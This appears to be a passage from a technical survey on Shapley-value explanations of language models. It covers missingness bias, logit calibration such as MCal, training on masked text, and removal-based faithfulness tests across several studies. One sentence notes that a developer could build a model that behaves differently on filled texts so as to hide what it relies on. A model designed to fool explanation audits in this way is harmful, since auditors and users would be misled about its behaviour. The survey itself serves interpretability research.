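Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often a superficial error in a model's outputs, which a small correction can fix. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for m classes, the corrected list is

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

where W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m offsets. A question with four possible answers needs only 20 fitted numbers.

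To fit them, MCal uses pairs of a complete text x and a version x′ with some words replaced. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\bigl(R(f(x')),\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\bigr)\bigr]$$

The target is the model's own answer to the complete text, even if that answer is wrong. This is appropriate because an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. The objective is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Fitting took at most five seconds in the runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed.

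The distortion varies with the amount of text removed, so they recommend fitting a separate corrector for each removal rate and using the nearest one. For text, they used rates from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of 10. The empty coalition's score, v(∅), therefore gets the corrector for 90 per cent, although it affects every player's Shapley value. A corrector for 100 per cent would be easy to add. Texts of the same length look alike once everything is removed, so it would only have to learn how often the model gives each answer to complete texts.

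The language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The filling replaced each absent word with the string "UNKWORDS". The table gives the missingness bias from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, averaged over the removal rates.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| "UNKWORDS", no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
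| Deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Retraining on altered texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Attention blocking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| One scale and offset per class | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

With four equally common answers, a model with a bias of 0.161 would choose one of them about 52 per cent of the time instead of 25, and a model with a bias of 0.0009 would choose it about 27 per cent of the time. By this measure, MCal removes nearly all the bias. Deletion reduces the bias slightly on one dataset and increases it on the other. Attention blocking helps a lot on MedQA but much less on MedMCQA.

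The temperature scaling figure of 0.781 for MedMCQA looks wrong. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which cannot change the top answer, so its row should match the row with no correction. The rows nearly match for MedQA, but the difference for MedMCQA has no obvious explanation.

The comparison with retraining also favours MCal, because MCal had a corrector for each replacement rate, while the retrained model learned from texts with about half their words replaced. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single corrector for all rates usually does worse than retraining. On tables, longer training also let retraining beat MCal in some cases. Retraining reduced the bias on brain scans from 0.118 to 0.0007, so its failure on text may be due more to this training run than to retraining in general.

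Reducing missingness bias does not necessarily improve explanations. Sridhar and colleagues tested SHAP explanations with and without MCal, and the corrected explanations were better at identifying inputs that preserve the model's confidence. But that test used brain scans and a single corrector. For text, they show an example with GPT-4o-mini and LIME, in which "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" gain importance and "suprapubic" loses some. Those changes make medical sense, but the model may not have relied on the medically relevant words, and they call for further tests. The effect of MCal on the quality of Shapley values for text is still unknown.

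### What the correction does to Shapley values

Suppose the score is the corrected logit of class c, and v_k(S) is the raw logit of class k. With a single corrector for all coalitions, the new value function is

$$\tilde v_c(S)=\sum_k W_{ck}\,v_k(S)+b_c$$

The offset b_c is the same before and after a player arrives, so it cancels. Linearity then gives

$$\phi_i(\tilde v_c)=\sum_k W_{ck}\,\phi_i(v_k)$$

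A single corrector therefore only recombines the Shapley values that each word already had for the different classes. If it just adds offsets, no value changes. Yet offsets alone could stop a model from predicting "healthy" for nearly every masked input, which would bring the measured missingness bias close to zero without changing the explanation.

The same is true of the correction in *Calibrate Before Use*. *RBCorr* (2026) describes it as dividing each answer's probability by its average probability for the content-free inputs. This subtracts a constant on the log-odds scale, and the constant cancels.

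Separate correctors for each removal rate can do more, but their offsets still have little effect. If every player is one word, the offset depends only on how many players are present. All players are interchangeable in that part of the game, so each of the n players gets the same amount:

$$\frac{b_{\text{full}}-b_{\text{empty}}}{n}$$

The offsets for all the partly filled texts cancel. The offsets for the full and empty texts can change the sign of a word's value, but not the ranking of the words or the differences between their values.

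Rescaling the logits by a different amount at each rate can change the ranking. The "not bad" example under deletion, with log-odds as the score, shows how the two kinds of correction differ.

| Correction to the log-odds | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.32 | −0.47 |
| Add 1 when one word is absent | +1.32 | −0.47 |
| Add 0.5 when both words are absent | +1.07 | −0.72 |
| Halve when one word is absent | +0.87 | −0.02 |

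Adding 1 to the log-odds of both one-word texts has no effect on the Shapley values, because the word added first gains 1, the word added second loses 1, and these changes cancel when averaged over both orders. Halving the log-odds of both texts brings the negative value of "bad" close to zero, and a stronger reduction would make it positive.

This result helps identify which distortions matter. If a marker shifts the log-odds by an amount that depends only on the number of markers, the shift cancels in comparisons between words. Markers distort these comparisons when they strengthen or weaken the effect of the remaining words, or when their own effect depends on which words remain. Using a separate corrector for each removal rate can partly undo a general strengthening or weakening. But the correctors receive only the logits, so they apply the same correction to different texts that produce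 the same logits at the same removal rate. If the score is a probability, the shifts no longer cancel, because converting logits into probabilities is not linear.

Correcting the full text's score also changes the number being explained. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between two corrected scores, which may not match the model's actual output. Leaving the full text's score uncorrected avoids this and still allows corrections for the other coalitions.

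Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, only rescales the logits, dividing them by a temperature fitted separately for each range of removal rates, with correct labels as targets. This never changes the top class, so it could not improve the missingness-bias measure even if it made every probability correct. ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by 7 to 92 per cent in the main experiments on tabular data and by at least 80 per cent on images. They did not test it on text.

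### Training on masked text

A more thorough solution is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that filled texts resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, with the label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between fillings almost disappeared.

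Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked tokens in half of each training batch, at rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent. As in masked diffusion, these rates match the Shapley weights for coalition sizes. They also cover the lightly masked texts that Hase and colleagues left out. Training took about twice as many passes through the data, but accuracy on complete texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets. After this training, the models performed about as well with every token masked as a model that always predicts the most common class.

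A statistical test also compared a model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. It usually flagged the masked texts as unfamiliar for ordinary classifiers but not for the retrained ones. The test can be wrong. On one synthetic dataset, it flagged fully masked texts as unfamiliar although the model handled them correctly.

Such training is simple for masked language models, but left-to-right models would first have to learn a mask token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest masking random input tokens during training while the model still learns to generate ordinary text. For a chat model, they mention an option that needs no training: stating in the prompt that "[REDACTED]" marks removed information. That sentence becomes part of the fixed text, so the analyst should check that it doesn't change the answer to the complete prompt.

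The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. Two models can give nearly the same predictions while relying on different inputs, as Frye and colleagues' two census networks did. An explanation of the retrained model may therefore be wrong about the original, even if the two models are similarly accurate and agree on complete texts.

The objection no longer applies if the retrained model is also the one in use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar recommend building in support for masks before deployment. For a model already in use, retraining can show how a similar model would behave if it had learned to handle missing words, rather than how the deployed model behaves. MCal changes less, but its corrected scores are not the original model's outputs either, so anyone who publishes them should include the uncorrected values.

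A developer can also exploit unfamiliar fillings to hide what a model relies on, by designing it to behave differently on filled texts.

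## Testing an explanation when the test also removes words

Nobody knows in advance which words a language model relied on, so there is no correct answer to compare an explanation with, even one corrected by a method such as MCal. Researchers instead use faithfulness tests, which check whether the words an explanation ranks highest drive the model's output. Checking that Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅) doesn't help, because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, any method that guarantees this sum passes trivially. The common tests remove words and measure the change in the output, so they also need a filling for the removed words.

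DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard tests. Let R be the set of top-ranked words, N the set of all words, and u(S) the model's score for its original answer when only the words in S remain. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=f(x)-u(N\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R)=f(x)-u(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the top-ranked words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low value is good, despite the name. DeYoung and colleagues delete the words and average the drops for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found that different faithfulness measures can rank explanations differently, and that these two distinguished explanations from random ones better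 than the others did.

The function u is a value function like v, but its filling can differ from the one used in the explanation. In the "not bad" example, the Shapley values under deletion rank "not" first. A test that also uses deletion gives the same ranking. Removing "not" lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.1, a comprehensiveness of 0.6, while removing "bad" gives 0.3. Keeping only "not" gives a sufficiency of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for "bad". If the test uses the infill instead, either word alone scores 0.3, so both words get 0.4 on both measures and the test ranks them equally.

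The sufficiency test depends more than the comprehensiveness test on what replaces the removed words. If R is the top fifth of the words, the sufficiency test removes four-fifths of the text, while the comprehensiveness test removes only one-fifth.

### When the test favours the explanation

If u and v use the same filling, the test evaluates the explanation on coalitions from the same game that produced it. For a linear model the advantage is complete, as in the loan experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues. With a reference r and weights w, the drop in score on either test is the sum of the Shapley values, wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), of the inputs that the test removes, so no other ranking can beat theirs. A test with another reference r′ favours the ranking by wᵢ(xᵢ − r′ᵢ), which may be different. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for other attribution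 methods. For a linear model, a test that sets inputs to zero favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and a test that adds uniform noise favours the gradient alone. (The gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input.)

The advantage is not guaranteed for language models, because they are not linear. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with a BERT classifier of film reviews in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They compared three explanation methods: deleting one word at a time, input marginalization (which averages over BERT's replacements) and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by replacing all the others with padding. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

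| Explanation method | Deletion test | BERT-replacement test | Padding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words in a similar way. This pattern is slightly less clear in the padding column because that test pads the lowest-ranked words, while the other two replace the highest-ranked ones. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared deletion with input marginalization.

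Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, and that nobody should use it to compare methods quantitatively. The first claim is exactly right when the test deletes a single word, because deleting one word is itself an attribution method. The second seems too strong for Shapley values. A test that fills in removed words the same way the explanation did can show whether a ranking summarizes v fairly, and a correctly calculated Shapley ranking can fail it. For example, if either of two words is enough to produce the output, removing only the top-ranked one changes nothing. But passing the test is no evidence that the ranking holds under a different filling.

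Searching for a set of words that does well on the test makes the problem worse. Hase and colleagues drew random sets of words, with a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation, and kept the set with the best score. On sufficiency, this beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the sets it found had an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points, so the model was more confident with most of the text missing than with all of it. When the model was trained on texts with missing words, the same search gave an average of 15.4 points. The near-perfect score therefore came partly from the first model's lack of training on such texts.

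Comparing an explanation with the words that people highlight avoids removing any words, but it assumes that models rely on the same words as people do. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer 64 per cent of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers might assign little importance to the question, and human annotators would probably judge that explanation wrong.

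### ICE and random word sets

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested the same explanations under two fillings and compared each one with random sets of words. ICE measures how much of the model's original signal the top-ranked words retain:

$$\text{retention}(R)=\frac{u(R)-f(\varnothing)}{f(x)-f(\varnothing)}$$

Here f(∅) is the score for an empty prompt. A retention of 1 means the top words alone give the full score, and 0 means they do no better than an empty prompt.

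Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the empty prompt. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The second filling, retrieval infill, replaces the unselected words with words from other examples in the dataset, excluding words that give away a label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". With the same model and explanation, the score falls to 0.61 and retention to 0.39.

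The second part of ICE is a control. For each text, it draws 50 random sets with as many tokens as the explanation selected, applies the same filling, and counts how many of them the explanation beats. In the illustration, this win rate is 92 per cent under deletion and 68 per cent under retrieval infill. Even 46 wins out of 50 is modest evidence from one text, since a random set would do that well about 10 per cent of the time (5/51). The main results therefore average over 500 examples per dataset. Basu and Chakraborty call an average win rate above 60 per cent faithful, 55 to 60 weakly faithful, 50 to 55 near random, and below 50 anti-faithful.

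Raw scores can be badly misleading without this control. In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps from the written reasoning of larger models. For Llama-70B on a commonsense quiz, comprehensiveness was 0.95, a high score, but the chosen steps beat only 19 per cent of random ones, because removing almost any step damaged the answer. Equal set sizes also matter. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests can unfairly penalize a method that removes a different amount of information.

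The main study covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long ones (IMDB), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and news topics (AG News). Each explanation consisted of the top 20 per cent of tokens, ranked by attention weights or gradients. The table gives the win rates for attention, first under deletion and then under retrieval infill. Bold marks the comparisons that crossed the 55 per cent threshold.

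| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | **60.6 → 52.4** | 44.0 → 38.3 | 64.0 → 68.2 | 70.8 → 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 → 45.5 | 50.3 → 49.4 | 66.6 → 65.5 | **57.0 → 51.1** |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 → 52.7 | 71.3 → 91.8 | **86.4 → 42.6** | 56.0 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 → 51.5 | **52.5 → 75.3** | 85.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 → 59.6 | 94.9 → 96.3 | 77.3 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 59.8 |
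| Mistral | 57.5 → 56.1 | 83.8 → 89.8 | 71.1 → 67.5 | 51.7 → 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | **62.2 → 53.9** | 84.6 → 80.5 | 63.7 → 65.5 | 49.4 → 46.7 |

Five of the 28 verdicts changed, though half of the pairs differed by less than three points. The published confidence intervals for other win rates extend two to five points either way, so LFM2's crossing on AG News could be noise. Llama 3.2's fall from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent on e-SNLI is too large to be noise. It also reversed the comparison with gradients, which had win rates of 83.7 per cent under deletion and 83.4 under retrieval infill. Words from other sentence pairs may introduce new contradictions, but that alone does not explain why Qwen stayed near 77 per cent on the same task.

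Deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 comparisons on shorter texts. On the long reviews, retrieval infill had the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review badly degrades it, while replacement words preserve its length. Neither method is therefore the cautious choice in general.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50 per cent, 14 of them for gradients. Half of the 18 were between 45 and 50 per cent, which is close to random. Gradients failed clearly on several short reviews, where they selected "a" over words such as "gorgeous" and lost to every random set under both fillings.

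In a check on 100 short reviews with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8 per cent when words were deleted, but only 12.9 per cent when they were replaced with the unknown-word marker and 13.4 per cent with the padding marker. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rates to degenerate outputs, but if the outputs were merely meaningless, one would expect a win rate near 50 per cent. The low rates may be partly due to ties, which ICE counts as losses. If many masked texts get the same score, the win rate falls even though no random set did better.

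The retention formula also fails when the full text scores lower than the empty prompt. The denominator is then negative, so the set with the lower score gets the higher retention. Comparing u(R) directly avoids this.

Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between fillings as strong evidence. Image experiments by Picard and colleagues suggest caution. They tested explanation methods by starting from a blank picture and adding the top-ranked pixels, and the methods came out in a similar order under 11 fillings. But 80 per cent of the test's score came from pictures unlike the training data, so it mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the picture look normal. ICE's retention test also keeps only a small part of the input, so two fillings could agree for the same reason, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

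### What carries over to Shapley values

ICE's main study did not test Shapley values. The most closely related method in ICE is LIME, which an appendix applies to BERT. On short reviews, LIME retained the most signal of four methods (0.617), but it beat the random sets by a statistically significant margin on only 11.4 per cent of those reviews, and on none of the long ones.

Scores for Shapley explanations should also depend on the test's filling, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the ranking of words, regardless of how it was produced. But the size of the effect in ICE does not carry over, because ICE tested attention weights and gradients, which come from the complete text, so only the test's filling varied. A Shapley explanation also uses a filling, which may match the test's and give the explanation the advantage that Ju and colleagues found.

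Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, varied both the explanation's filling and the test's filling for small neural networks on tables, using two Shapley estimators and a gradient method. They measured the area between the performance curves for removing inputs in random order and in order of importance. The explanation's filling affected this area. Averaged over methods, datasets and test fillings, the area was 0.195 when explanations of single records used a sample of training records as references, and 0.037 when they used the record's five nearest neighbours. They also found that replacing inputs with the most distant values possible made performance collapse, sometimes below that of a model trained on shuffled labels, so a steep fall does not prove that an explanation is good.

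The nearest evidence for language models comes from *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024). The paper tested KernelSHAP, a Shapley estimator, and several other attribution methods on Gemma-2b, using seven ways of replacing the top-ranked tokens. On a version of the model fine-tuned for the task, all seven gave similar rankings of the attribution methods. On the general instruction-tuned version, only three did, and those three used an editor model to write fluent replacements. When KernelSHAP's top tokens were deleted, masked or blocked, 74 to nearly 100 per cent of the short reviews were abnormally unlikely under the instruction-tuned model. With an editor, the figure was under 7 per cent.

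KernelSHAP did little better than choosing tokens at random. On short reviews with the fine-tuned model, one editor had to rewrite an average of 44.1 per cent of the tokens to change the answer when it followed KernelSHAP's ranking, compared with 44.6 per cent for a random ranking and 33.5 per cent for a simple gradient method. This is weak evidence against Shapley values for two reasons. First, the editor was given the target label, so its replacements were not neutral. Second, to explain why the model chose one label over another, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scaled each label's vector of KernelSHAP scores to the same length before subtracting them. Shapley values are linear, so the values for the difference between the model's outputs for two labels are the difference between the two labels' unscaled Shapley values. Rescaling them before subtracting can change how the tokens rank.

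The missing experiment would compute Shapley values for the same texts under deletion, random-sample and conditional filling, then test each set of values under all three. The results where the fillings match would show how large the built-in advantage is from testing an explanation with the filling used to compute it. The other results would show whether the top words still beat random words when the test removes words differently.

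### A test procedure

An analyst with a single set of explanations can run a smaller version:

1. Choose at least two test fillings, including one that played no part in making the explanation. They should fail in different ways. Deletion and random-sample filling are a good pair. [MASK] on a well-trained masked model and a conditional filling are a poor one, because both bring in guesses about the missing words. A fixed replacement word also favours words far from it in meaning, as *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes.
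2. Keep the players, the score and the rest of the prompt fixed. In ICE, rewording the prompt moved GPT-2's win rate for attention on short reviews from 72.7 to 43.4 per cent, more than most changes of filling did.
3. Rank the players by signed value towards the model's answer, so that words that opposed it do not count as support. Measure both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10, 20 and 50 per cent.
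4. For each size, draw at least 50 random sets with the same number of players and roughly the same number of tokens. Apply the same filling, with the same replacement text where it uses one, and count a tie as half a win.
5. Average the win rates over a few hundred texts. Report them separately for each filling, with confidence intervals from resampling the texts.

With two fillings, two measures and three sizes, this takes about 600 model calls per text if each filled text needs one call. That is just over 1 per cent of the 50,000 calls Mohammadi used for one explanation. If the top words do better than random ones only under the explanation's own filling, the analyst should present the ranking as describing the model's behaviour under that filling. If they do worse under both fillings, the analyst should first repeat the Shapley calculation with new random orders, because a ranking that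 changes from run to run cannot pass any of these tests reliably.

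## Studies in which the filling could change the conclusion

Most studies that explain a language model with Shapley values use only one filling. For a few studies, readers can judge whether another filling would have changed the conclusion, either because the authors tried a second one or because they reported enough numbers to trace where the result comes from.

### Random and conditional filling on BERT and RoBERTa

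Lu compared random-sample and conditional filling and concluded that both can misstate which words matter. In the review "plot is fun but confusing", "confusing" and "fun" are the most influential words under both fillings, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" change with the filling and with the number of texts sampled.

Lu counts these changes as errors because they depart from a "faithful" ranking: "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". Researchers proposed several rankings and used removal tests to choose between them. In the main experiments, these tests removed at most half of the words, which in a five-word review means the top two or three. If the faithful ranking was chosen with the same tests, there was little basis for ordering the remaining words. The example is therefore good evidence that the middle of the ranking is unstable, but it does little to establish the correct order.

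A second example shows a larger change. For "most new movies have a bright sheen", which the classifier rates as positive, the two fillings rank the words as follows:

- Random-sample: "bright", "sheen", "have", "new", "a", "movies", "most"
- Conditional: "bright", "movies", "new", "most", "have", "sheen", "a"

"Sheen" drops from second to sixth, and "movies" rises from sixth to second. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An analyst would report the same top word under both fillings but a different top three.

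The full experiments covered film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp-2), sentence pairs (SNLI), requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) and newsgroup posts (20Newsgroup). Lu scored the explanations with tests that replaced words with padding or deleted them. Both tests differ from the two fillings used in the explanations, which avoids the built-in advantage that Ju and colleagues found. With BERT, random-sample filling did better than conditional filling on SST-2, Yelp-2 and SNLI. The table gives comprehensiveness for three of the datasets when padding replaced the top fifth of the words. Higher scores are better, and the last two columns include Lu's proposed reweighting.

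| Dataset | Random | Conditional | Random, reweighted | Conditional, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.388 | 0.352 | 0.553 | 0.464 |
| SNIPS | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.310 |
| 20Newsgroup | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.701 | 0.595 |

Conditional filling beat random-sample filling on the newsgroup posts, so neither is better in general. The conditional explanations improved significantly when Lu trained BERT further on the five datasets before using it to fill gaps, so the infill model matters too. Even then, some completions were not fluent, such as "most new movies have gone the back".

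The comparison also puts conditional filling at a disadvantage. Under random-sample filling, the runs with and without a word share one sampled text, so much of the sampled words' effect cancels. Conditional filling draws new replacements for each run because the kept words differ. This is a valid way to estimate conditional values, but it adds noise, which makes the rankings less accurate and lowers their test scores. The figures in the table come from only 100 samples per word. They varied little over five repetitions, but noise could still be a problem because it would lower the average score in every repetition. The main experiments used 1,000 samples, so noise should matter less there.

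Padding and deletion gave identical results on RoBERTa. Lu suggests that RoBERTa's training makes it robust to such changes. A simpler explanation is that the software skipped the padding tokens, which would make the two tests equivalent.

Lu also compared the explanations with rankings by one human researcher and by GPT-4, using between 74 and 86 short texts for each model and dataset. The human and GPT-4 agreed well with each other, with average rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. The Shapley rankings agreed with the human only weakly:

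| Model and dataset | Random | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.097 | 0.115 |
| BERT, SNIPS | 0.129 | 0.165 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.095 | 0.173 |
| RoBERTa, SNIPS | 0.129 | −0.001 |

Conditional filling gives rankings closer to the human ranking in three of the four rows, although it did worse than random-sample filling in the removal tests on SST-2 with BERT. With so few texts, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Low agreement is also weak evidence against either filling, because the human and GPT-4 rankings did no better than the Shapley rankings in the removal tests.

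There is therefore good evidence that the filling changes the ranking of individual words for these classifiers, but much weaker evidence that random-sample filling is better.

### What the reweighting does to a word's value

The reweighted explanations did best in the table, but their values are no longer Shapley values. Let x₁ be the text with the word and x₂ the text with a replacement. Lu's uncertainty weight h, which is at most 1, multiplies only the score of x₂. The word's credit in one run is then

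$$f(x_1)-h\,f(x_2)=\bigl[f(x_1)-f(x_2)\bigr]+(1-h)\,f(x_2)$$

The bracket is the ordinary contribution. The last term is a bonus that can never be negative, because the score is a probability.

Suppose the classifier gives 0.8 both with and without the word, so the word's credit should be zero. With a weight of 0.9, it gets 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. If the replacement is a strong word that makes the classifier 95 per cent sure of one of two labels, the weight is about 0.29 and the credit rises to 0.57. In a twenty-word review with an average weight of 0.9 and an average score of 0.6 for x₂, these unearned credits add up to about 1.2, more than the range of a probability.

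A positive value therefore does not show that a word raised the score. The ranking can still be useful, because a bonus of the same size for every word would leave the order unchanged. In fact, if the words' effects simply add up and h is constant, the reweighted value of word i is

$$\frac{1+h}{2}\,\phi_i+\text{constant}$$

and the ranking is the same as before. Any improvement must then come from interactions between words or from differences in the weights. The experiments do not separate the two. The reweighted values are best treated as importance scores that did well in removal tests, with no meaning attached to their signs or their total.

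In an appendix to the same paper, Lu makes another argument against conditional filling, but it fails because the values are wrong. The example uses the same two always-equal inputs as Janzing and colleagues' example, but with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 0), Lu gives conditional values of 3/2 and −1/2 and calls the explanation misleading. These values sum to 1, but they should sum to f(1, 0) − v(∅), which is zero because f(1, 0) and the average output v(∅) are both 1.

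The values for the coalitions show where the error comes from. Keeping only x₁ = 1 makes the other input 1 as well, so v is 2. Keeping only x₂ = 0 makes v equal to 0. The correct Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(2-1)+(1-0)]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(0-1)+(1-2)]=-1$$

Setting v(∅) to zero instead gives 3/2 and −1/2. The input (1, 0) also has probability zero in this example, since the two features are always equal. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur, and on these random-sample and conditional filling give identical values. Each feature gets −1/2 for (0, 0) and +1/2 for (1, 1).

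### "Token noise" and the underscore

The term "token noise" comes from the working paper *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* (Mohammadi, March 2024). The results below come from the current version, which has a new title and uses newer models. Mohammadi concludes that when language models stand in for survey respondents, the models' choices can depend more on a question's wording than on the products it describes.

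In some of the tests, the model received the complete question, so the choice of filling could not change the findings. Adding four invisible characters after the flight question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered the same probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593.

The same is nearly true of what Mohammadi calls the edit game. Its players are changes to the question, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or changing the price of flight A by 150 dollars. When a player is absent, the original wording stays, so every coalition is a complete question that a researcher could have written. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, ten rewordings together got more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For two Gemma models, the price change got more credit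 on three-quarters of them. These results depend on the alternative wordings chosen, but not on how a model reacts to blanks.

The claim that the wording gets most of the credit comes from the word game, where the filling matters. Each absent word becomes an underscore. An absent line break is deleted, and so is an absent comma after a price, because an underscore there would attach to the price. The spaces between words always stay. The empty coalition is therefore one line of underscores and spaces. With this filling, the prices and travel times received less than half of the credit for all four models and all three kinds of product.

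Mohammadi repeated the word game for Qwen on the sixteen flight questions with an empty string in place of each absent word, and then with five sets of random tokens. Each set has its own fixed replacements, so it works like a reference filling with a nonsensical reference. The table compares the results with those for underscores. The sign comparison covers 784 values, one for each of the 49 players in each of the 16 questions.

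| Filling | Median share of credit for prices and times | Values with the same sign as under underscores | Median rank correlation with underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underscore | 19.1% | – | – |
| Empty string | 24.6% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Random tokens, set 1 | 21.8% | 75% | 0.65 |
| Random tokens, set 2 | 21.8% | 71% | 0.64 |
| Random tokens, set 3 | 23.3% | 72% | 0.64 |
| Random tokens, set 4 | 22.4% | 73% | 0.59 |
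| Random tokens, set 5 | 19.4% | 74% | 0.58 |

Prices and times get less than half of the credit under every filling, so the main conclusion holds for this model and these questions. Explanations of individual words are much less stable. Between 25 and 29 per cent of the values change sign, so a word that seemed to favour flight A under one filling often seems to favour flight B under another. The share of credit ignores signs, so it does not show these changes.

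Some of the changes probably involve values close to zero. Qwen's scores are also less precise. Mohammadi reports a measurement floor of 0.31 log-odds for Qwen and less than a millionth for the other three models. But the filling has a much larger effect than the scale. Switching from log-odds to probabilities, with the same underscores and model outputs, changed only 11 per cent of the signs and gave a rank correlation of 0.94.

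The conclusion is more at risk for Gemma 4 31B than for Qwen. Gemma's median share on smartphone questions was 40.1 per cent with underscores as the filling. The empty string raised Qwen's share by a factor of about 1.3, and the same factor would raise Gemma's to just over half. The check on Qwen therefore does not establish that the share stays below half for every model under other fillings. It also does not establish that differences between models would stay the same, because underscores may affect each model differently.

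Muse Glimmer's explanation shows how blanks can inflate the credit for an instruction. Its most influential word in the flight question was the "B." at the end of "Answer with a single letter, A or B.", with a Shapley value of −1.30. Added alone to the line of underscores, "B." moved the log-odds by −4.94. This is hardly surprising, since a model that sees one letter among blanks has little else to answer with. In the complete prompt, removing words one at a time gives a different picture:

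| Group of four words or values | Sum of Shapley values, ignoring signs | Sum of effects when removed one at a time, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Two prices and two travel times | 0.79 | 7.63 |
| Four most influential other words | 3.41 | 7.94 |

The four other words matter more than four times as much as the prices and times by Shapley value, but the two groups matter about equally when only one word is missing. Mohammadi writes that Muse Glimmer's answer depends more on how it was told to answer than on the flights. This fairly describes the average over prompts full of underscores, but not how the model depends on the question as written.

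The two games also give different results about which words matter. Mohammadi compared the credit each rewording received in the edit game with the credit the affected words received in the word game. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 for the four models. The games measure different things, so their results need not agree, but the edit game is the better guide for someone choosing which words of a prompt to rewrite.

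An analyst can measure a marker's own effect directly by making the marker a player, as Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) do with the underscore in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=" after every subset of ten worked examples, preceded by at most one instruction, and replaced absent parts with an empty string. One of the possible instructions was a lone underscore, so their 8,192 prompts include 1,024 pairs that differ only in whether an underscore comes first. An analyst could run the same comparison before choosing a marker for a Shapley explanation.

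Lauziere and colleagues conclude that wrong examples, such as "1+2=4", make both models worse at the sum, while correct examples do not always help. This conclusion is probably less sensitive to the filling than a word-level result, because removing a whole example leaves an ordinary prompt with fewer examples. It could still change if the absent examples were replaced by correct ones, because a wrong example would then be compared with one that may help, instead of with no example.

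### Blanked digits in a chain of thought

Leo Gao's 2023 post, *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, is about the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, called chain of thought. Gao used Shapley values to study which earlier numbers a model relies on when it writes each new number in a calculation. The players are the earlier numbers, the score is the log-probability of the new number, and an underscore replaces each absent number.

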